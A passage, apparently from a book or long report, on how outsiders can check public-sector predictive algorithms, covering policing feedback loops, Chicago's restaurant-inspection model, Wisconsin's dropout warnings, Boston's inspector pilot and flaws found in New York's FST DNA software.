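The proof does not establish how long this takes, and with a gap this small it takes a very long time. On the average path, B's records grow by a factor of about 2.14 each time A's double. If both districts started with 100 records, B would not have twice as many as A until A had about 100,000. The shift is faster when the gap is larger or when the model discards old records, because the older, more balanced data no longer dilute the new. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day in two parts of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the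 urn converged on sending the officer only to the first area, which had 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a repair that changes only what goes into the file. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls come from different districts. The chance of a new record is A's share × λ_A × B's share for A, and B's share × λ_B × A's share for B. Both products include both shares, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever is already in the urn. In the 60:40 example with equal rates, both chances are 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2.4%.

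In effect, the force discards 60% of what it finds in district A because it spends 60% of its time there. It could instead keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often officers visit the district, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. Neither method requires access to the prediction program's internal workings, which helps an agency that bought the program from a company.

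Reported incidents don't need this filter, and they weaken the feedback loop on their own. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the first Oakland area a share of about 60%. The correct share is 56.7%, and discoveries alone produce a share of 100%.

The correction depends on the generous assumptions that a visit uncovers crime at the true local rate and that residents report it at the true rate too. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result. They also have the officer choose between the two districts at random, so each always has some chance of a visit. A department that patrols only its twenty highest-scoring locations gives every other location no chance of a visit, and weighting the data cannot make up for records that were never made.

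### A test with Oakland's drug records

The best-known outside test of a policing algorithm came a year before the urn paper. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, had published its method in a scientific journal. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac applied the method to Oakland's public records of drug crimes.

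PredPol adapted the method from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and gives square n, at time t, the predicted crime rate

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_n is the square's long-run background rate and the sum runs over the past crimes there, at times t_i. Each one raises the forecast at once by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The police can enter only the crimes they know about, so a drug deal that no officer saw adds nothing.

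To find out how far police records differed from actual drug use, Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each square without using police data. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city once they accounted for population density, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard. These areas, where most residents are non-white and many are poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

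Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly picked the places where the police had already made arrests. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

That result shows a model reproducing a bias in its data, which can happen without a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac reran the year's predictions, adding 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square, as if officers found more because they were there, and feeding the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted rate in flagged squares exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. This shows what the algorithm does if extra patrols produce extra records, but the 20% was an assumption, and Oakland's police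 might have found more or less.

Lum and Isaac tested a published method on public data. No police force was running the system they simulated, and Oakland never used PredPol. According to *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, a reply in The Appeal by the study's defenders, the city budgeted $158,400 for the software, but the police cancelled after an internal committee found no credible evidence that it reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

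### The developers' reply

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company left drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, he said it used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, answered that he and Lum had chosen drug crime because a health survey provided an independent check on it. He also cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

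The objection has some force. The owner of a stolen car usually notices and calls the police whether or not a patrol was nearby. The philosophy paper *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* adds that the owner seldom knows the thief's race, so prejudice against the thief cannot affect the decision to call. It concludes that the case for a self-fulfilling prophecy is inconclusive when forecasts rely on such reports. But in a survey cited in the same paper, 78% of white Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, compared with 54% of African Americans. A model trained on reports could therefore send too few police to a Black neighbourhood.

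The developers also had field evidence. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham co-founded PredPol. Each day officers received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

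The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, but arrests inside the boxes rose sharply on the algorithm's days, as the table shows. Brantingham and colleagues adjusted the North Hollywood figures because the algorithm had fewer days there.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
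|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the boxes the algorithm chose. Relative to reported crime, arrests fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions.

Isaac disputed this. He divided the arrests by each group's population and found a significant rise for Black residents inside the algorithm's boxes. His statistical test is weak, though, because he ran it on arrests per 100,000 residents instead of arrest counts. In Foothill, where few residents are Black, this makes a rise from two arrests to nine look like much stronger evidence than it is. His stronger criticism is that many of the arrests in these divisions were for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession, rather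 than the burglaries and car thefts the algorithm was forecasting. Officers it sent to a place could have been finding other reasons to arrest people.

Neither analysis tests for a feedback loop. The same division supplied crime records on both kinds of day, so if patrols had distorted those records, later maps of both kinds could have been worse. The trial also lasted less than eight months in each division. Brantingham and colleagues limit their reassurance to reported crimes of the kinds they studied. They say pessimism may be justified if a department feeds in arrests or offences that officers pursue at their discretion, which is close to what Lum and Isaac had argued.

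More recent work suggests that older methods of directing patrols have the same weakness. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing with Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's method with hot spots policing, in which a department maps where past crimes were densest and sends officers there. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of noticing a given crime, so two officers had a 75% chance between them, and the crimes they noticed went into the next day's forecast.

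Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol's method was more accurate and usually fairer over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the less fair of the two in a longer run. In some settings the loop drew police towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. Loops do not always harm the same group, so a city cannot assume that another city's result applies to it. Semsar and colleagues, whose own study is also a simulation, remark that few studies have examined how such biases develop in real deployments.

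### Why Chicago is less exposed

Kannan and colleagues point out that Chicago has a lower risk of a feedback loop because it eventually inspects every establishment. A restaurant with a low score is still inspected by the end of the cycle, so the city can find out if the score was wrong. A benefits office that investigates only its highest-scoring claims could miss the same mistake for years.

However, Kannan and colleagues see another way a loop could arise. Even without seeing the scores, an inspector who finds a restaurant near the top of the schedule may guess that the model flagged it and inspect it more strictly. Something similar may have happened in Los Angeles where, according to Isaac, a deputy police chief said officers felt "hyper-alert" in the areas PredPol marked.

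In Chicago, this loop would not require retraining the model, because a critical violation at the last inspection already raises a restaurant's score. A restaurant with an early slot could get a citation that a more lenient inspector would not have written, and that citation would help it get an early slot next time. The score also rises with time since the last inspection, which counteracts the loop, but only slightly. All else equal, another restaurant would have to go more than four years longer without an inspection to match the effect of one critical citation.

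Kannan and colleagues raise this as a possibility and have no evidence that it happened. They attribute the risk to the choice of outcome, citing earlier warnings that an agency should not predict something its own staff control. An inspector's citation is such an outcome. Inspectors would have much less control over the result of a laboratory test for bacteria, although they would still choose where to take the sample.

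### What an outsider needs to detect a loop

From source code, an outsider can usually tell whether a loop is possible. The main things to check are whether the outcome comes from visits that the scores direct, and whether past outcomes return as inputs or as new training data. Finding out whether a loop has actually formed takes evidence collected over time:

- Successive versions of the model, each with its training data, to show whether districts that got more visits rose in the ranking after each refit.
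- Dated scores, together with what staff did about them. Otherwise nobody can separate visits that the model prompted from those officials would have made anyway.
- Records of the cases that officials did not select, including their scores. A file of completed investigations leaves these out.
- A note of how the agency learned of each incident, so that reviewers can separate what officers discovered from what the public reported.
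- Results from some cases that the agency chose at random.

A single release of code and data rarely includes these, because it captures one moment, often before the system has had time to affect anything. In Chicago's release, for example, the training and test records end in October 2014. The health department began using the model in early 2015, so the files cannot contain any effect of the model on inspections. The city's data portal has later results, but Kannan and colleagues note that it lacks some of the model's inputs, so an outsider cannot fully reconstruct the score each restaurant had when the city scheduled its inspection.

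Dated predictions alone are not enough to check for a feedback loop, even when there are millions of them. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments, which reporters had found unprotected online. To learn how officers used the predictions, the journalists filed more than 100 public records requests, but most agencies refused. In the eleven that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in a predicted area was about the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that day. This is evidence against the simple idea that each prediction leads to more arrests. But only one department provided more than a few days of records on when officers responded to predictions, and those records were too sparse to be reliable. The Markup therefore could not tell whether police had followed the predictions.

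Random selection is the most useful item on the list because it reveals a feedback loop and also weakens it. Ensign and colleagues point out that in the urn model, an officer who picks a district by coin toss each day will eventually learn the true rate in each. An agency can get much of this benefit without giving up its scores. A benefits office could choose 900 of every 1,000 investigations by score and draw the other 100 at random from all claims. If errors in the random cases were equally common in two districts, but the model scored one district far higher, the office would have good reason to suspect its training data. It could also refit the model with the random cases weighted to represent all claims.

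The drawback of random checks is that they turn up fewer errors, and an agency needs to run many of them. Suppose 10% of claims in one district contain errors and 5% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 435 random investigations in each district. For a difference between 10% and 11%, it would need nearly 15,000 in each. Random checks can therefore expose a large distortion at a tolerable cost, but a small one could persist for years before anyone had enough data to show it.

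## Checking claims about what the model achieved

Random checks can show whether an agency's scores are accurate, but not whether using them improved anything. Chicago's claim that its model finds critical violations seven days earlier compares two schedules, but each routine inspection happens on only one date, so one of the schedules is always hypothetical. When the city tested the model in 2014, it simulated the model's schedule. Now that the health department uses the model, nobody can look up when inspectors would have arrived without it.

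The City of Chicago calls the 2014 test a "retrodiction", a prediction of something that has already happened. This is more accurate than some other descriptions, which make the test sound like a trial of the new schedule. Schenk's page about the project, *Food Inspections*, calls it a "citywide experiment" after which inspectors found critical violations 25 percent faster. One advantage of the retrodiction is that the scores cannot have influenced what inspectors cited, because the analysts calculated them only after the inspections were over.

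### Reordering past inspections

The analysts reassigned the original inspection dates in order of risk score, keeping each inspection's inspector and result. The table below shows this reordering for six invented restaurants, with two visits a day for three days.

| Restaurant | Inspector | Actual day | Critical violation? | Risk score | Day after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No | 8% | 3 |
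| B | 2 | 1 | Yes | 12% | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | No | 25% | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | Yes | 30% | 1 |
| E | 1 | 3 | No | 5% | 3 |
| F | 2 | 3 | Yes | 40% | 1 |

The inspectors found critical violations at B, D and F on days 1, 2 and 3, an average of day 2. In the new order, they would find the same violations on days 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33. The simulation would therefore credit the model with finding critical violations two-thirds of a day earlier on average, even though it delays finding the one at B.

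Chicago's figure of 7.4 days is an average from the same calculation for 258 restaurants. The standard deviation is 25 days, so the margin of error is about three days either way if one treats the 258 as a random sample. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger worry.

### What the simulation takes for granted

When the simulation moves the visit to restaurant F from day 3 to day 1, it moves the violation too. But if F's refrigerator broke down on day 2, an inspector who came on day 1 would have found nothing wrong, and the fault could have lasted until the next routine inspection, perhaps six months later. The simulation would still count the violation as found two days earlier. Similarly, restaurant A was clean on day 1 but might not have been on day 3.

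Kannan and colleagues call this the time invariance assumption. Under it, an establishment that failed on one day of the test period would have failed on any other day, and one that passed would have passed. The assumption is more plausible for some violations than for others. A kitchen without adequate hand-washing facilities will probably still lack them next week, but food at the wrong temperature, which inspectors cite in 9.3% of routine inspections, can be a problem for only one afternoon. The city's public inspection dataset, *Food Inspections*, carries a disclaimer that an inspector's findings may not reflect conditions at other times.

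The assumption conflicts with the model, which gives the same restaurant a higher score on a hotter day. Its temperature coefficient implies that a restaurant with a 15% chance of a critical violation on a warm September day would have about a 13% chance on an October day 30 degrees cooler. That change is small, but it reflects only the weather and not events the model has no input for, such as a refrigerator breaking down.

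The simulation also assumes that the city can swap inspections freely among days and inspectors. In the invented schedule, inspector 2 now makes both visits on day 1, and inspector 1 has nothing to do until day 2. Singh and colleagues ask whether Chicago's other inspectors would wait while the purple group, the strictest, did its visits, and whether the purple group would then sit idle.

In the city's test, the model put all of the purple group's inspections among the first 234. At the test period's average pace, 234 inspections take about nine days, so the purple inspectors would have had to do two months of routine work in that time and would then have had none for the next seven weeks.

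The health department could give some of those early visits to other inspectors, but the results might change because a more lenient inspector might not have cited the same violation. Singh and colleagues warn that efficiency gains calculated without considering such limits "may be illusory". Sorting each group's visits separately, which they tested as a way to improve fairness, also keeps each group's daily workload the same. Like the city's method, it still doesn't account for travel time.

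Even with the same inspector, the order of visits can affect the result. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting an establishment with worse compliance. They also found that citations fall by 3.2 percent with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's article on the research, *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. A schedule that begins with the riskiest restaurants would send inspectors from one bad kitchen to another, so they might cite more in the first weeks and less in the last. The simulation doesn't account for this because it leaves the citations from each inspection unchanged.

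Finally, the analysts reordered only the visits that inspectors had already made in those two months. In daily use, the model can also bring a December visit forward into that period or push an October visit out of it. The real gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the gain measured over two months.

### Testing whether the date matters

Outsiders could test time invariance because Chicago publishes the date and result of every inspection. Kannan and colleagues used 50,462 routine inspections from January 2010 to June 2018 to plot how often inspectors found particular violations in each month's inspections. Two violations that they describe as temperature-related, one for food temperature and one for food storage facilities, were more frequent in summer.

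That pattern could arise even if no restaurant changed from month to month. If inspectors visited more seafood restaurants in July, for example, July would look worse. Kannan and colleagues therefore examined 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains and controlled for the chain. Branches of a chain tend to share menus, equipment and procedures, so this compares more similar restaurants. Both violations were still more common in warmer months.

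This is good evidence against the strict form of the assumption, in which the date makes no difference at all, but it is weaker evidence about the seven-day figure. A difference between January and July does not show that many restaurants go from safe to unsafe within a few weeks, and Kannan and colleagues do not estimate how far the city's figure would fall if violations came and went. Singh and colleagues found that repeat visits to a restaurant by the same inspector group did not always have the same result, but those visits could be months apart and a group contains several inspectors. Correcting the seven-day figure would require knowing how long a typical violation lasts, and inspectors record only the day they found it.

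### Before and after the launch

The health department planned to evaluate the program after a year. In an article quoted by Braverman, Raed Mansour of the department said he expected the results to match or exceed those of the test. In 2019, Kannan and colleagues still found it unclear whether the model had helped inspectors discover violations earlier.

They tried to find out by comparing hit rates before and after January 2015, both for routine inspections and for 17,088 inspections that followed complaints. They reasoned that if the model caught problems early, diners would have less to complain about. The hit rate of routine inspections should then stay level or rise, and that of complaint inspections should stay level or fall.

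Instead, both rose. In routine inspections, citations became more frequent for five kinds of critical violation, including food temperature and employee hygiene, and less frequent for one, cross-contamination. Kannan and colleagues offered two explanations unrelated to the model. Restaurants had opened and closed since 2015, which could have changed how common violations were, and better training could have made inspectors stricter.

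Kannan and colleagues met health department staff in person. The staff, who did not normally compare hit rates in this way, took particular interest in the chart. After some questions, they gave another possible explanation for the increase, which was that the inspection program had made changes in response to feedback from the state health department. Nobody could have learned this from the repository, and it is hard to check without knowing what changed and when. With a date, an outsider could see whether citations jumped at that point.

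The rise in both kinds of inspection suggests that something other than the model contributed, since the model schedules only routine visits. But it does not refute the seven-day claim. A week is only about 4% of the usual six months between routine visits, and changes in training, enforcement and the restaurants themselves could easily hide an improvement that small.

The test also makes the questionable assumption that a smaller share of complaints would lead to citations if the model worked. If earlier visits prevented the milder complaints, the remaining ones would be about worse kitchens, and the share that led to a citation could rise even though the model was working. The number of complaints per restaurant would be easier to interpret, although it also depends on how readily people complain.

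Extending the comparison would be difficult. Chicago still publishes its inspection results, but it adopted a new food code in July 2018 and no longer sorts violations into the same categories.

### Why a higher hit rate can be good or bad news

If an agency can visit only some of its cases, a higher hit rate may mean it is choosing them better. But Chicago visits every establishment, so if violations did not come and go, changing the order of visits would not change the hit rate over a full cycle. A rise must therefore come from worse kitchens, stricter inspectors or a change in which violations are present on the day of the visit.

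Kannan and colleagues point out that a rise in the hit rate can count as success or failure. Inspectors are finding hazards, which is part of their job. But inspections are also supposed to teach restaurants to follow the rules, and more violations may mean that this isn't working, since the hit rate would be zero if all of a city's restaurants were safe.

Hit rates can also mislead when comparing two programs. Chicago experimented with FINDER, a system that used Google users' symptom searches and location data to flag restaurants where people might have fallen ill. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found violations, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections. But FINDER led to inspections of only 132 establishments, about 69 of which had violations, while routine inspections found violations on about 2,155 of 9,495 visits. FINDER also couldn't flag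 a restaurant until somebody was ill, while routine inspections are meant to prevent illness.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to measuring what a deployed model achieved. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. The researchers obtained nearly a decade of data from the state education department and focused on about 215,000 eighth graders whose later graduation they could check.

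The predictions ranked students well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. But the department wanted schools to help the students it flagged so that more of them would graduate than predicted. The high-risk group's lower graduation rate cannot show whether that happened, because those students were at greater risk to begin with.

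Perdomo and colleagues got around this by using how DEWS assigned labels. The system predicted each student's probability of graduating, then added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03. If even the upper figure was below 0.785, the student got a high-risk label. Two students with upper figures of 0.784 and 0.786 were practically identical, but the first had a high-risk label and the second a moderate one. If the label led to useful help, students just below 0.785 should graduate at a higher rate than students just above it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

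With u for the upper figure, and D equal to 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one, the team fitted

graduation rate = α + τD + γ(u − 0.785) + βD(u − 0.785)

to students within 0.01 of the line. The terms with γ and β let the graduation rate change gradually with the score, at a different slope on each side. The constant α is the rate just above the line, and τ is the jump, which is the effect of the label.

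The estimate of τ was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For the line between low and moderate risk, it was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Even in such a large dataset, only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk line to count toward the estimate.

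This design needs far weaker assumptions than Chicago's reordering because it compares real outcomes for students who received different labels. But it covers only students near a cutoff between labels, and it measures the effect of the label rather than of the whole system. A counsellor who ignored the labels and read the scores might have helped students on both sides of the cutoff equally. About two-thirds of districts logged in to see their scores each year, and the state recommended but did not require that schools start with high-risk students. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded. If the true effect is zero, the data cannot show whether the help didn't work or students didn't receive it.

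Randomised trials of similar systems have been no more encouraging, although they were short. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 federal trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which about half of the schools, chosen at random, introduced early warnings. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the warnings had no effect on the other measured outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

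Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about a student, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as school size and local income. They then took the 11% of students each model ranked at highest risk, matching the share that DEWS labelled high risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual data and 68% in the group chosen from school and district data alone. If help raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group would raise the statewide rate by 0.55 points.

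That equality depends on the help working equally well in both groups, an assumption the team considers reasonable but did not test. The simpler method would also overlook struggling students in good schools. Still, it would be cheaper and require less personal data, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the method offered a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Perdomo and colleagues, who published the study at a computing conference in 2025, warn against applying its lessons to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

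### Whether Boston's inspectors followed the list

Chicago's simulation assumes that inspectors follow the ranking. Boston tested this in the field. It had held an open tournament to predict restaurant violations. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues reported in *Crowdsourcing City Government* that the algorithms were reasonably accurate on inspections carried out after contestants submitted their entries. In theory, one winning algorithm would make inspections 40% more efficient.

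Boston then tried it with its inspectors in February and March 2016. The same team describes the pilot in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019) and at greater length in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022). Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so which restaurants they chose mattered more than in Chicago.

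The pilot compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The tournament's winning algorithm combined past violations with data from Yelp. The city mixed the top choices from all three into one list for each inspector, in random order. Inspectors knew that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but the city did not tell them that an algorithm had picked them.

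The city gave each violation one, two or five points for severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, while those that an algorithm had ranked highly averaged about five points more, equivalent to one more violation of the most serious kind. The simple and sophisticated algorithms performed almost equally well, though the pilot was too small to rule out a fairly large difference between them.

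But the inspectors mostly went where they had planned. The table counts restaurants that only one method placed in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant highly | Restaurants | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% |
| Tournament algorithm only | 108 | 27% |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% |

Inspectors could have had good reasons to skip a suggestion, and the one they gave most often was that the lists ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often skipped an algorithm's suggestion that was closer than the restaurant they visited next. The inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue or more popular restaurants. The team concluded that inspectors had given up much of the algorithms' advantage without gaining much in return.

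The pilot's results are also incomplete because inspectors chose which restaurants to visit. They reached 361 of the 1,042 restaurants the city listed, and nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors skipped suggestions that they rightly thought were safe, the algorithms' true advantage would be smaller. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had simply taken the algorithms' highest-ranked suggestions and found that they had not, which makes such skipping less likely but does not rule it out.

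In Chicago a manager assigns the visits, so inspectors may have less freedom to depart from the ranking, but the manager can also depart from it. Discretion is common elsewhere. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments for *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), the published version of the Boston study, and all of them left inspectors considerable freedom to choose. In one department described in the 2022 draft, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations.

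### What outsiders can refute, and what takes an experiment

With published code and data, outsiders can refute a claim that depends on the records alone. They can rerun a simulation and show that the gain shrinks in other months, or that the simulated schedule gives some inspectors seven times their normal workload. They can also test whether a complicated model beats a simple rule, such as ranking restaurants by past violations, which nearly matched the tournament winner in Boston. They can reject a before-and-after claim if the same change appears in cases where the model wasn't used.

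Outsiders cannot confirm that Chicago's inspectors find violations seven days earlier, because no record shows what an inspector would have found on a day without an inspection. In agencies where staff act on every case above a fixed score, outsiders could repeat the Wisconsin method if they had each person's score, the action taken and the outcome. They would usually need private access, since few agencies could post such records online. The method would not work in Chicago, which has no fixed cutoff score.

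Chicago could test time invariance directly by randomly assigning high-scoring restaurants to be inspected either now or six weeks later. If violations persist, both groups should fail equally often, apart from any effect of the weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 25%, the city would need about 1,250 restaurants in each group. At the 2014 pace, that many routine inspections would take three months, or about 15 months if only a fifth of visits went to qualifying restaurants.

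The department could test the whole system by scheduling a random half of each inspector's restaurants by score and the other half in the usual order, without telling inspectors which was which. It would need to record the visits inspectors actually made, and to count complaints and reported illnesses as well as citations. Restaurants scheduled in the usual order would wait no longer than they did before the city had a model. Only the department can run this experiment, but if it published the random assignments with the results, anyone could check its conclusion.

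## Checking the program itself for errors

The checks so far don't test whether the program calculates what the agency says it calculates. A programmer can misread a rule, or fix one fault in a way that changes other results. Outsiders can look for such errors by reading the source code, running test cases, or writing a second program from the agency's description and comparing the results.

Suppose a benefits agency says that its risk score rises if a claimant missed an appointment in the past 12 months, but the code counts back only 12 days. Someone reading the code might notice the number 12 next to a variable measured in days. Someone with a working copy of the program could enter two invented claimants who differ only in an appointment missed six months ago, and see that they get the same score. Someone with neither the code nor a working copy could write their own version from the agency's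 description and compare its scores with the ones real claimants received. The scores would differ for people whose last missed appointment was between 12 days and 12 months ago.

Outsiders have tried these methods on a DNA program in New York, a benefits program in Spain and an epidemic model in Britain. Officials relied on all three. Unlike Chicago's model, none of them ranks cases by risk, but a predictive model can contain the same kinds of error.

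### New York's DNA software

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) estimated how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA, such as traces on a gun, pointed to a particular suspect. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's crime lab, developed the program and began using it in 2011. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the lab used it in about 1,350 cases before phasing it out at the start of 2017.

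FST compared DNA at 15 places, called loci. Everyone has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, and some alleles are more common than others. For each locus the program calculated a likelihood ratio,

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

where E is the DNA evidence, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that the suspect did not. It then multiplied the 15 ratios together. A result above 1 favours the prosecution, and a result below 1 favours the defence. The lab described a ratio of up to 10 as limited support, up to 100 as moderate, up to 1,000 as strong and anything higher as very strong. Because alleles are more common in some populations than in others, FST repeated the calculation for four populations and the lab reported the lowest answer.

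Defence lawyers asked for the source code for years, and the lab refused, calling it proprietary. So Clinton Hughes, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, built a second program with the help of college interns, using the calculations the lab said it used. They ran it on the data from the lab's validation study. Torres, a colleague of Hughes, recalls that the two programs agreed in many cases and differed in others, and that the team could not work out why. The fault could have been in either program, and scientists have no agreed correct likelihood ratio to check against, even for a mixture made in a laboratory. The disagreement was therefore a good reason to ask for the code, but it did not prove that FST was wrong.

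FST's code became public through a federal gun case. Police had found two guns, and FST gave ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other in favour of the defendant, Kevin Johnson, having contributed DNA. In July 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant. She ordered the lab to give it to the defence but barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist who reviewed it for the defence, wrote that the correctness of the program's behaviour "should be seriously questioned", but could not publicly explain why. In September 2017 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, asked the judge to lift the order. The lab did not oppose the request, and she agreed in October. ProPublica then posted the code on GitHub.

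### A step missing from the lab's description

Adams had found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each locus, it adds up the frequencies of the alleles in the evidence, separately for each of the four populations. If the total reaches 97% in any one population, the program drops that locus from the calculation. The programmers had described this step in a comment, where anyone reading that part of the code could have learned about it. But *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* points out that the step contradicted the method the lab had described in court testimony and scientific papers.

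If the alleles in the mixture at such a locus make up 97% of those in the population, then about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) have no others, so being one of them hardly counts against a suspect. The other 6% have at least one allele that is absent from the mixture. For a suspect in this group, the locus is evidence of innocence, though not proof, because a test can fail to detect an allele.

Suppose the ratios for 14 loci multiply to 20, and the 15th locus, where the suspect's allele is missing, has a ratio of 0.02. With all 15 loci the result is 0.4, which slightly favours the defence. If the program drops the 15th locus, the result is 20, and the lab reports moderate support for the prosecution.

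In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured how often this mattered. Their team included Adams and Hughes, so it was not neutral, but anyone could repeat the test with the published code. They ran two copies of FST, one with the function switched off, on the 439 mixtures from the lab's validation study. The function removed data from 104 mixtures (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them, a total of 28,000 comparisons.

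Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. The counts in their appendix, added up in the table below, support a weaker claim.

| Result for people who had not contributed | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the defence | 27,976 | 27,977 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0 |
| Limited support for the prosecution | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate support | 4 | 7 |
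| Strong support | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong support | 1 | 1 |

In this test, FST produced 23 false matches, results that wrongly favoured the prosecution, whether the function was on or off. With the function on, nine of them counted as moderate support or stronger, compared with five when it was off. The function also changed which comparisons gave false matches. Four or five switched from favouring the defence to favouring the prosecution, and about as many switched the other way (the paper's text and its table differ by one).

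It also caused errors in the other direction. When Matthews and colleagues tested true contributors, the lab's verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons, and the program wrongly excluded three contributors it had previously included.

In 2017 Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the lab, stated in an affidavit that soon after FST launched in 2011, staff had discovered a problem with its mathematics that could skew results. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of it and resumed casework that summer after a "performance check". They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. Lien argued that they did not need to tell the commission because the change did not affect the methodology. The lab dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic and said it stood behind the science.

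Matthews and colleagues think the lab added the function during this rewrite to avoid impossible totals above 100%. Torres thought Lien might have been describing a different change. The lab was right that the function barely affected most results. But its argument about methodology is hard to accept because the function discarded data from almost a quarter of the mixtures in the study that led to the program's approval. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the lab meant to harm defendants, and describe the function as a sloppy fix made without considering its effect on them.

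### Spain's electricity discount

Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The discount was 25% or 40% in 2018, according to the competition regulator, CNMC (2018). The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. It gives no reason when it reports that someone does not qualify.

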